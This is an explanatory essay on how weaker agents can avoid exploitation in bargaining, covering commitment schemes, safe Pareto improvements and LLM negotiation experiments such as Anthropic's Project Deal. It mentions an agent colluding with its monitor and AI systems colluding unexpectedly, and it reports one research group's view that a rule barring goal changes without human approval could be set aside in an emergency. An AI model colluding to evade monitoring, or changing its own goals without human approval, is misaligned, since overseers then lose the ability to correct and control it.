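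Alice has to do the enormous additions, so the method suits cases where she has far more computing power than the agent checking her work. Computer scientists proved around 1990 that a checker with modest computing time can verify in this way anything that a computer could work out with a reasonable amount of memory, if the prover is powerful enough. UK AISI suggests studying cases in which both sides have limited computing power but the side relying on the other has much less, and points to proof systems with this kind of gap. One drawback is that honest proposers lose the deal if they lack the computing power to produce a proof.

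A proof about the contract does not settle facts about the world. The average of 30 assumes that all four cases are equally likely. If Alice knows that the answer to x will be yes only one time in ten, the contract is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14

to Bob, which is less than his no-deal payoff of 20. Her proof was valid, and he has still suffered absolute exploitation. Nor can a proof show that she will be able to pay, or that whoever reports on x and y will be honest.

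Even with the facts settled, Bob is protected only against what the proof rules out. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that, like FairBot, never cooperate when the opponent defects. That guarantee is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the bargain over 100, Alice can give Bob a valid proof that he will get more than 20 and still offer him only 21.

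### Refusing some unfair offers

To get more than 21, Bob has to be willing to turn down some deals that would benefit him. He could refuse every offer below 50. But if Alice sincerely believes she deserves 60, they both end up with 20.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a rule by which an agent loses less: accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one. In his example, a fair bargain gives each player 12 and failure to agree gives each 8. A player that holds this view of fairness should refuse 11 for itself and 13 for the other side, because accepting would reward the other side for claiming too much. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side.

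Bob can achieve the same thing by refusing at random. Udell (2022), in *Abadarian Trades*, describes a policy of accepting unfair offers less often the more unfair they are, so that the proposer never gains by making them. Suppose Bob regards 50 as fair. At that split, Alice gains 30 over her no-deal payoff. If she offers him x, she keeps 100 − x and gains 80 − x when he accepts. He therefore accepts with a probability just under

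30/(80 − x)

If she offers 40, this is 30/40, or 0.75. She then averages

0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50

so she might as well have offered 50. The table shows the averages if Bob accepts with exactly the probability in the formula.

| Alice offers Bob | He accepts with probability | Alice averages | Bob averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 50 | 35 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 50 | 26 |
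| 25 | 0.55 | 50 | 22.7 |

The formula has to use gains over no deal. If Bob compared shares instead, he would accept 40 with probability 50/60, and Alice would average 53.3. *Probabilistic Negotiation* also recommends that Bob set his acceptance probability slightly further below the limit for worse offers, so that the proposer's average payoff falls as the offer becomes less fair.

The rule requires only one division and one random number, so Bob can follow it even with very little computing power. The drawback is that he refuses some deals. If Alice honestly thinks that a 60/40 split is fair and keeps offering him 40, he loses an average of 5 units per bargain compared with always accepting, and she loses 10.

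Both sides may want to protect themselves in this way. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other considers its fair share. If Alice favours 60/40 and Bob favours 50/50, she gets 50, he gets 40, and 10 units go to waste. Another participant objected that Bob's idea of fairness would then affect only Alice's payoff, so he could lower her share, or threaten to, without reducing his own. Under Yudkowsky's rule, each agent loses something by claiming more, which gives it a reason to keep its claims modest.

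Alice can defeat randomised refusal in several ways. As with Bob's coin toss, if she can predict his random number, she can offer 40 only when he will accept it. She also loses less from a refusal if she can find another partner, and Yudkowsky warns that the rule has to take the other side's alternatives into account. If she could get 45 elsewhere, Bob would have to accept an offer of 40 only a third of the time to keep her average at 50. If she can keep trying identical Bobs without losing anything, any positive probability of acceptance is too high, because one of them will eventually accept.

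The rule also has no effect on Alice if she doesn't respond to it. A commenter on Udell's post argued that binding oneself to a fair division is an attempt to win a commitment race, not a way to prevent one. If she has already committed to a different split, Bob loses the trade.

### When Alice misstates her preferences

Bob's formula depends on what Alice would gain from each division, and she may lie about this. Suppose he regards an equal split of the gains as fair, and she tells him that her no-deal payoff is 40 when it is really 20. The gains from a deal then appear to be 40 instead of 60. Bob concludes that 60/40 is fair and accepts 40 every time, so Alice gains 10 units by lying.

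Kokotajlo raised this problem in the discussion of Udell's post. Tom Shlomi replied that lying is a problem for every bargaining solution that leaves no gains unused, so it isn't specific to random refusal. He cited a general theorem that any method nobody can manipulate by lying amounts to a lottery over rules that each either let one party dictate the outcome or choose between only two possible outcomes.

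In the bargain over 100, one such lottery is a coin toss for the whole amount. Each side gets 50 on average, and Bob doesn't need to know anything about Alice. But she has to agree to the toss in advance, and she won't if she expects to get more than 50 by bargaining. The toss can also waste gains when the two sides value different things.

Shlomi also points out that Bob can often estimate what Alice wants, especially if everything at stake has a price. If Bob can read Alice's program, she can't simply lie about her preferences, but she might have given the program preferences that differ from her own. Shlomi suggests that Bob should then bargain as if the program had Alice's preferences. To do this, Bob needs to know the program's history as well as its code.

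### Hiring a stronger agent

Bob could also pay Carol, who can compute as much as Alice, to bargain for him. If he would have got 25 on his own and Carol gets him 50, a fee of one fifth of his gain over 20 comes to 6, leaving him with 44.

Bob, the weaker agent, has to deal with Carol, a stronger agent whose methods he can't follow. UK AISI cites a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll that a linear contract, which pays the hired agent a fixed share of the gain, is optimal when the person paying doesn't know what the agent can do. Suppose Bob knows of one method that would gain him 30 and cost Carol 2. If he pays her a fifth of his gain, that method would earn her 6 − 2 = 4. She would use another method only if it earned her at least 4, which means it would have to gain Bob at least 20. He can therefore be sure of keeping at least 16 without knowing anything else about her.

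A flat bonus gives him no such assurance. If he promises her 6 for any deal that gains him at least 5, she can accept Alice's first offer of 25 and collect the bonus. He then has 19, less than he would have had without a deal.

Carroll's result assumes that the hired agent has no option that would severely harm the person paying, such as sabotage, and taking a bribe can be such an option. If Carol settles for 25 instead of 50, Alice gains 25 and Carol's fee falls by only 5. Alice can pay her 6 to do it and keep 19. A higher percentage doesn't solve this, because Alice's gain exceeds Carol's loss unless Bob gives Carol everything. Carol needs something else to lose. If Bob discovers one bribe in ten and would then end a relationship worth V to her, she refuses any bribe that Alice can afford when

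5 + 0.1V > 25, which means V > 200

Bob could hire a checker to review Carol's work, but Alice might bribe the checker too, or Carol might collude with it. For AI systems, UK AISI lists as open problems how to prevent collusion between an agent and its monitor, and what it means for two models to be independent. If Carol and her checker are copies of the same model, an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

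Even so, by hiring Carol, Bob replaces many hard contracts with a single easy one. He can write her terms in his simple language, check them once and let her handle a thousand bargains. He can also compare her results with those of other agents in similar bargains.

### Competition between proposers

Suppose Dana, another strong agent, could also produce 100 units with Bob, and she and Alice each get 20 if he chooses the other. Bob takes the higher offer. If Alice offers 25, Dana does better by offering 26 than by losing him, and the bidding continues until Bob gets about 80. This is much more than an equal split would give him, and he only has to compare two offers.

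The economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argue that competitive markets can protect even agents who would be easy to exploit. If several rivals could profit by exploiting Bob, they compete for the chance by offering him better terms.

How well this works depends on how much the exploitation destroys. Suppose a clause that Bob doesn't understand costs him 40 and brings the proposer 30, with 10 going to waste. If Alice is the only proposer, she offers what looks like 21, and he ends up with −19. If Dana can use the same clause, they bid until the winner would be no better off than without a deal. A contract that appears to give Bob x leaves the winner with

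100 − x + 30 = 20, which means x = 110

Bob actually gets 110 − 40 = 70. Competition returns everything the clause took from him except the 10 it wasted. But an honest proposer can offer at most 80, so Bob always chooses a contract with the clause. If the clause cost him 100 and still brought the proposer only 30, he would end up with 10, which is absolute exploitation even though neither proposer profits from it.

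Dana can gain by exposing the clause. If she shows Bob that Alice's contract is really worth 70 and offers him an honest 75, he accepts, and she keeps 25 instead of 20. Bob has to be able to follow her explanation, but he doesn't need to find the problem himself.

Alice and Dana would both prefer not to compete, because if they take turns and always offer 21, each averages 49.5 instead of about 20. UK AISI warns that AI systems may collude in unexpected ways, which would make it harder to detect. Competition also requires that Bob can choose his partner, so it doesn't protect him if only Alice has what he needs or if she threatens to sabotage him.

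### Making failed bargains less costly

Bob's defences or incompatible commitments sometimes prevent a deal. If that leads to conflict, both sides can end up with much less than 20. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022 to reduce this damage. In their model, Alice and Bob each send a delegate to bargain. By default, each delegate pursues the true preferences of the person it represents. Alice and Bob can instead agree to give the delegates different preferences, chosen so that both Alice and Bob do at least as well as they would have by default, however the delegates would have bargained.

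Agents often can't agree on what would have happened without a safe Pareto improvement. If Alice and Bob each expect the other to give in, neither will accept an even split, and each also strengthens their position by stating that expectation. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because it doesn't depend on who is right.

The simplest kind replaces a real conflict with a simulated one. Two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had in the war. In the bargain over 100, suppose that Alice and Bob can each demand 75, and that a clash leads to mutual sabotage and leaves each with 5. Bob gives in 60 percent of the time, Alice gives in 10 percent of the time, and they clash 30 percent of the time. Alice averages

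0.6 × 75 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 = 49

and Bob averages 24. Now they agree to make the same demands as before but to walk away with 20 each if they clash. Each gains 15 in 30 percent of cases, which raises their averages to 53.5 and 28.5.

Bob is better off, but Alice still gets 25 more than he does. The agreement makes failure less harmful but doesn't change the terms of success. If Bob gives in more often because he is weaker, he is still exploited just as much in relative terms.

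### Token games

Simulated conflict works only if the two sides can show each other how they would have bargained. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that rely only on promises others can check afterwards. One method is a token game, in which the players write their moves on paper and reveal them at the same time. The moves have no direct effect, but the players have promised to take particular real actions depending on the result.

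A follow-up paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), lets the players also promise payments. Its opening example is a game of chicken in which each player, here Alice and Bob, dares or swerves. Bob can also concede, which gives Alice 8 and him 0 whatever she does. Swerving is always better for him than conceding, so he would never concede on his own. The table lists Alice's payoff first.

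| What they write down | Original game | Token game | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob concedes, Alice pays him 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob concedes, Alice pays him 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob concedes, Alice pays him 4 |

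Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the two games pose the same strategic problem, and a player who would have dared in one should dare in the other. Whatever the players do, neither gets less than in the original game. They could not simply have agreed on one outcome, because if each expected to get 5 in the original game, they would have needed a total of 10, and the most they can produce is 8.

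The argument rests on two assumptions: players never use a move that is worse than another in every case, and they play games with the same structure in the same way.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 results show that finding a safe Pareto improvement can be easy or hard, depending on what the players can promise.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether giving up particular moves is a safe improvement | As hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points |
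| Deciding whether any set of moves exists that the players could safely give up | NP-complete |
| Deciding whether a token game with lotteries would work | Efficient algorithm |
| Finding a way for one player to act on its own revealed default | NP-hard |

If all players can reveal what they would have done and act on it jointly, an improvement exists whenever the original game could end in an outcome that leaves gains unused. So the easy cases are mostly those where the players make their promises together. Bob can also check an improvement that Alice proposes instead of finding one himself. If she sends him a token game with the rule "half the payoff plus 2.5", the check takes one multiplication and one addition per payoff.

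Token games don't help in the bargain over 100, with or without payments between the players. The agreements 75/25 and 25/75 both use up all 100 units, so neither can change without making one player worse off. Each player's new payoffs must also lie on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. Since 25 and 75 stay the same, the line leaves every payoff unchanged, including the 5 after a clash.

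The 2026 paper avoids this by bringing in an outside investor. Alice and Bob promise that if their token demands clash, they will peacefully produce the 100 units, keep 5 each and pay the other 90 to whoever holds a certain security. They sell the security before they bargain and split the money equally. An investor who expects a clash 30 percent of the time will pay up to 27 for it. At that price, Alice's and Bob's averages each rise by 13.5, to 62.5 and 37.5. These add up to the full 100, so nothing is wasted, but the difference between them is still 25.

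The scheme works only if the investor can't influence the bargaining, Alice and Bob make no other commitments before the sale, and the price doesn't change what they expect of each other. They can put the money in escrow so that the price stays hidden until they have finished bargaining.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing payments made improvements by token game much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since they could redistribute the gains.

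### Why an agent might refuse to take part

An agreement that would leave both sides better off if they bargained as planned may still change how they bargain. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to settle for 50 or demand 75, and a clash would leave her with 5. She does better to demand 75 if the chance that Bob gives in is more than 45/70, or about 64 percent. If an agreement raises her payoff from a clash to 20, the threshold falls to 30/55, or about 55 percent. If Alice puts the chance at 60 percent, she will settle without the agreement but demand 75 with it, so Bob would be right to refuse it.

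The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two conditions that might reassure Bob. The first is that Alice makes the same demands as she would if he did not take part. The second, stricter condition is that she makes the same demands as she would if she had known in advance that he wouldn't. For example, if she demands 60 percent whether or not he takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent had she known he would refuse, she meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

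*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) works out when each side would choose to take part out of self-interest. The agents submit programs that can read each other. In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their employers. The first employer gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, the second gets the reverse, and both get 1 from slot 3. If each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both employers get 0.

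A renegotiating program has an ordinary program as its default. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates and works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. Here, both could propose slot 3 whenever their first choices clash.

Each agent loses nothing by using such a program, provided it is certain that the other won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate, and it may gain if the other is also willing. But the two programs may propose different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on how the other program chooses its own set. The programs then pick an efficient outcome from those that both accept.

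Under similar assumptions, each agent is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is 1 for each employer in the scheduling example. Roughly, an agent can safely accept a fallback that leaves the other side no better off than if the other side had given in completely, because the other side then gains nothing by holding out for the fallback.

The guarantee is weak in the bargain over 100. A division that gives Bob nothing is efficient, so he is guaranteed only 0, which is less than the 5 he gets after a clash. The two agents may still agree to fall back on 20 each, but the theorem doesn't imply that they will. The guarantee would become valuable if conflict could leave Bob with less than 0, for example by destroying 50 units of his other property.

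The Center on Long-Term Risk has since questioned the assumptions. Alice might not study Bob's program in detail and might simply bargain harder against anyone who accepts safe Pareto improvements. The Center also thinks the procedure in the 2024 paper needs reworking because it offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation. Each side must also verify how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances, which may be particularly difficult for a weaker agent.

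### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal might be easier to verify. Bob builds a program to protect something he doesn't value, such as a worthless digital coin, and the program treats a threat to the coin like a threat to his property. If destroying the coin costs Alice slightly less than sabotage, or if the program gives in slightly more readily to protect the coin, she prefers to threaten the coin. If Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, he loses nothing he values.

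Alice has to verify that Bob's program will respond this way, so the stronger agent does most of the checking. But Bob gives in as often as before. If he would have accepted 6 units to avoid sabotage, he now accepts 6 to save the coin, although he could have had 20 if Alice had left him alone. The order of Bob's decisions also matters. If he chooses how stubborn to be before he adopts the surrogate goal, he can be reckless because he knows he has nothing real to lose, and Alice has less reason to go along with the surrogate goal.

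The Center's 2026 research agenda therefore focuses largely on keeping such options open. An early AI system might close them off by committing itself to simple demands before considering alternatives, or its developers might do so by forbidding it to change its goals without human approval. The developers' rule would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach anyone, even though the rule seems prudent. The Center plans to test whether current language models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. In its experience so far, the models reason poorly about the subject even when given extensive background material.

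## What happens when stronger and weaker language models negotiate

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 Anthropic employees let the company's Claude models buy and sell belongings for them in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

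Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know about the different models. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

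Haiku was assigned at random, so differences between the two groups are probably due to the model. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
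| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The estimates imply that an item costs $5.13 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. That is about a quarter of the mean price of $20.05, and the median price was only $12. The four markets produced 782 deals, an average of 5.7 per person in each market, so two fewer deals is a large drop and may matter even more than the price difference.

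Haiku lost some of this money before any haggling began. An Opus agent selling a lab-grown ruby asked for $60, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The opening prices account for $20 of the $30 difference, and a buyer didn't need to reason better than Haiku to gain that part.

When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item, so much of it probably arose because different items were traded. Even the estimates for the same item may be too high, because Opus agents may have been better at finding promising trading partners. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic did not try to make the market particularly competitive.

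### What people with the weaker model noticed

Anthropic later showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the results from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If the model made no difference to their preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

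Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak evidence for this because only 28 people took part in the comparison, and at least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The almost identical fairness ratings are more convincing.

Relative exploitation is easy to miss. One participant's Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. In an ordinary market, a seller who wants to get rid of a broken bike may be happy with $38 and has no way of knowing that a stronger agent would have sold it for $27 more. The participants in this survey could at least compare markets.

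### Better models or better instructions

Some participants told their agents to be friendly and others told them to bargain hard, but hard bargaining brought no clear benefit. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to make a sale.

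The comparison is less reliable than the one between models because participants chose their own instructions. Anthropic also notes that its finding is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects how well they do.

Anthropic addressed this in a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open trading floor. Afterwards, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

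Instructions matter less, as the theory of commitment would suggest. An order to "bargain hard" is private, and nothing holds the agent to it. The other side cannot verify the order, so it has no more reason to give in to this agent than to any other that makes a low offer.

Project Swap also measured how well the agents predicted the preferences of the people they represented. Participants ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 percent of the 45 possible pairs. Random guessing would agree on half. If an agent's mistakes were spread evenly over all pairs, 39 percent of the swaps it rated as improvements would leave its person with a book they liked less. The real losses are probably smaller, because books that a person likes about equally are the easiest to confuse.

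Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their participants, and less because of how they traded. Similarly, in Project Deal's real market, one participant's Opus agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Such a person may be worse off than without the deal, even though nobody exploited his agent. More computing power would not have given the agent the missing information about what he owned.

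### What a weaker model costs its user

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) compared nine models, from the older GPT-3.5 to the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model bargained with every model, including itself, as both buyer and seller. They haggled over the prices of 50 real products, including electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Both sides were told the retail price, but only the seller was told the wholesale cost and only the buyer was told its budget. Each pairing negotiated over each product at five different budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each.

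To measure how much worse a negotiator does with a weaker model, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases in which seven pairings of models had all reached a deal. The baseline was two copies of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with each other. This is close to what relative exploitation requires, which is a comparison with an equally capable agent.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Average payment compared with baseline |
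|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

Zhu and colleagues describe the last three rows as sellers earning 7 to 14 percent less. Those percentages measure the drop in price, and the drop in profit can be much larger because the seller's cost stays the same. Suppose a product retails for $100 and costs the seller $80. At the average discounts in the table, DeepSeek-R1 would sell it to its own copy for about $94 and make $14, while GPT-3.5 would sell it for about $83 and make less than $3, or about four fifths less profit. If the seller's cost were $60, GPT-3.5 would make about a third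 less. The payment figures also mostly reflect the most expensive products, since the average payment in the baseline was $1.4 million.

When GPT-3.5 was the seller, its average discount across the whole tournament varied by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers. Its losses therefore came mainly from its own tendency to cut the price, and the buyer's ability made little difference. For the same reason, its result against DeepSeek-R1 does not show that DeepSeek-R1 found out how low it would go.

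When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points. A capable seller therefore mattered much more than a capable buyer in this experiment, whereas the two effects were almost equal in Project Deal. The set-up may explain the difference, because Zhu and colleagues' agents bargained down from a retail price that both knew, and the buyer always had to make the first offer.

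Even the smaller loss for buyers could add up. Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers who rely on a small model on their own device while large merchants use more capable ones in the cloud. Similar gaps could arise between firms. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, Walmart already uses negotiation agents from the company Pactum for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers.

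### Deals that are worse than no deal

So far, the weaker side has usually gained something from the deal. Zhu and colleagues also found cases in which an agent agreed to a price it had been instructed to refuse. Sellers had to refuse anything below the wholesale cost, and buyers anything above their budget.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
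| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

A seller that accepts less than its cost ends up worse off than if it had walked away, so this is absolute exploitation. It requires no threat or hidden clause. The agent knew its cost and only had to compare it with the price. The problem was worst when the buyer's budget was 20 percent below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed. In that setting, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5 percent of cases.

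Buying above budget is harder to classify. If a user sets a budget of $90 for something worth $110 to them, and the agent pays $95, the user still gains $15. But if the budget is all the money in their account, the purchase may leave them with an overdraft.

The owner of a weak language model can let the model negotiate but have a simple program approve the deal. If the program refuses any price below cost, the owner never sells at a loss. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* similarly treats automatic verification of profits as necessary for weaker models and considers lighter monitoring sufficient for stronger ones. The program protects the owner from absolute exploitation, but it would still approve a sale at $83 when the cost is $80 and a better agent would have got $94.

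### Giving away the limit

Buyers also lost money by revealing their budgets. When the budget was 20 percent above the retail price, some buyers paid more than the retail price. In the transcripts Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the budget early in the conversation. Buyers had instructions not to reveal it unless necessary, but many did. The seller then based its offers on that number, and the buyer accepted without objecting. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

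These sellers learned the buyer's budget by asking for it, which a stronger agent could otherwise learn by running the buyer's program. The sellers' advantage therefore did not require much computation, and buyers could have avoided the loss by keeping their budget secret.

Whether the loss counts as absolute exploitation depends on the buyer's alternatives. Suppose the product is worth $130 to the user, its retail price is $100 and the agent pays $115. If no other shop sells it, the user gains $15. If the user could have bought it elsewhere for $100, the no-deal payoff was $30, so the agent's purchase leaves the user $15 worse off.

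Buyers with smaller budgets got larger discounts, and the highest average discount for any budget was almost 9 percentage points above the lowest. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents with ample money settling too early, often by accepting the first price within their budget. That may be true, but part of the difference arises because a low budget rules out small discounts. If a product retails for $100 and costs the seller $80, a buyer with a budget of $90 can't accept a discount of less than 10 percent without breaking its instructions. If the seller insists on more than $90, there is no deal, so the negotiation doesn't lower the average discount.

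A user could still benefit from setting a budget below what they can afford. It works like a fixed demand. Suppose the product is worth $110 to the user, and an agent with a generous budget buys it for $94, a gain of $16. With a limit of $90, the gain from a deal is at least $20, but some sellers will refuse. If f is the fraction that refuse and the rest sell for exactly $90, the limit is worthwhile when

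20(1 − f) > 16, which means f < 0.2

This assumes that the agent respects its limit, which the weakest models in the experiment often failed to do. A seller also can't verify that the limit exists. If the agent says it has only $90, the seller may take this for an ordinary bargaining tactic.

### Failed and delayed deals

An agent that gets good prices can still do badly if it makes too few deals. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit on the sales it completed, but completed so few that its total profit suffered. GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed many deals, but at thin margins. GPT-4.1 did best overall, with 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 12 times. The model o3 got the best prices in both roles but closed fewer deals than average at every budget level.

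All seven pairings reached a deal in each of the 39 cases, so the comparison of payments in those cases leaves out losses from failed negotiations.

Refusing was sometimes correct, however. The buyer's budget equaled the seller's cost in one of the five budget settings and was only 80 percent of that cost in another. So a seller that insisted on a profit and a buyer that stayed within its budget could reach a deal in at most 60 percent of the negotiations. GPT-3.5 had a high rate of completed deals partly because it accepted some it should have turned down.

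Some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final offer, until the 30 rounds ran out. This was most common among weaker buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares language models with a Bayesian benchmark. The benchmark is how agents would bargain if they updated their beliefs about each other's private information by the rules of probability. The language models agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations and achieved 95.4 percent of the largest possible joint gains, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for the benchmark.

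The 95.4 percent does not include the cost of delay. If the gains shrank by 10 percent with each round, the additional 1.73 rounds would reduce them by about a sixth. The delay would hurt both sides, so its cost reflects poor bargaining in general, not how much a stronger model takes from a weaker one.

### Capability is not the same as computing power

These experiments compare models that differ in much more than computational bounds. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 come from different companies and had different training. If one gets better prices, that may be because it learned more about negotiation, is less accommodating or follows its instructions more closely.

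Zhu and colleagues came closer to isolating computing power by comparing six versions of Qwen2.5, which range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). These models bargained with each other and with DeepSeek-R1. Larger versions generally got larger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, but it also tends to know more and follow instructions better, so even this comparison does not separate computing power from other abilities.

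The number of parameters also doesn't determine how much computation a model uses in a negotiation. For models of this kind, computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of words the model reads and writes. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes 10,000 words of reasoning before each offer therefore does about four times as much computation as a model with 32 billion parameters that writes 500 words. A cleaner experiment would use the same model on both sides and let one side reason at greater length.

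Models that bargain better do not always make fewer mistakes. o3 got the best prices but went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Nor does a model need more computing power to avoid accepting a price below cost, because comparing two numbers takes very little computation. These experiments measure the financial cost of being represented by a particular model, which is useful for anyone choosing one but is weaker evidence of what extra computation is worth.

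### Haggling without binding commitments

Anthropic's two experiments and the one by Zhu and colleagues tested only haggling. The agents could make offers, refuse them and call an offer final, but they could not bind themselves to a policy that the other side could verify. Nor could they read each other's programs or set terms that depended on what those programs were. The experiments therefore did not test whether a stronger agent can use detailed commitments to exploit a weaker one.

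Such commitments could widen or narrow the gap. If Opus could read every Haiku agent's instructions, it could commit to demanding the highest price each would pay. But if Haiku could first commit, in a way Opus could verify, to selling the ruby for no less than $60, Opus's skill at haggling would help it little.

Even the simple commitments studied in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* would let Haiku rule out low prices. Program equilibrium would require more, because the models would have to bargain through programs that can read each other's code.

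An experimenter could add both possibilities to Project Deal's design. In some markets, the agents would only haggle. In others, they could also publish a fixed price, and in a third group they could publish a program that the other side can read. Each market would pair Opus with Opus, Opus with Haiku and Haiku with Haiku. If Haiku did worse against Opus with readable programs than with haggling, while pairs of equal models split the gains about as before, Opus would be gaining from its ability to use detailed commitments. If Haiku did better with a fixed price, which is the simplest commitment, that commitment would be protecting the weaker agent.

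The experiment would also have to record each person's true price limits and count the negotiations that failed. Otherwise researchers could not tell whether a Haiku agent had sold too cheaply or at a loss, and they would miss cases where two agents locked in incompatible demands and made no deal.
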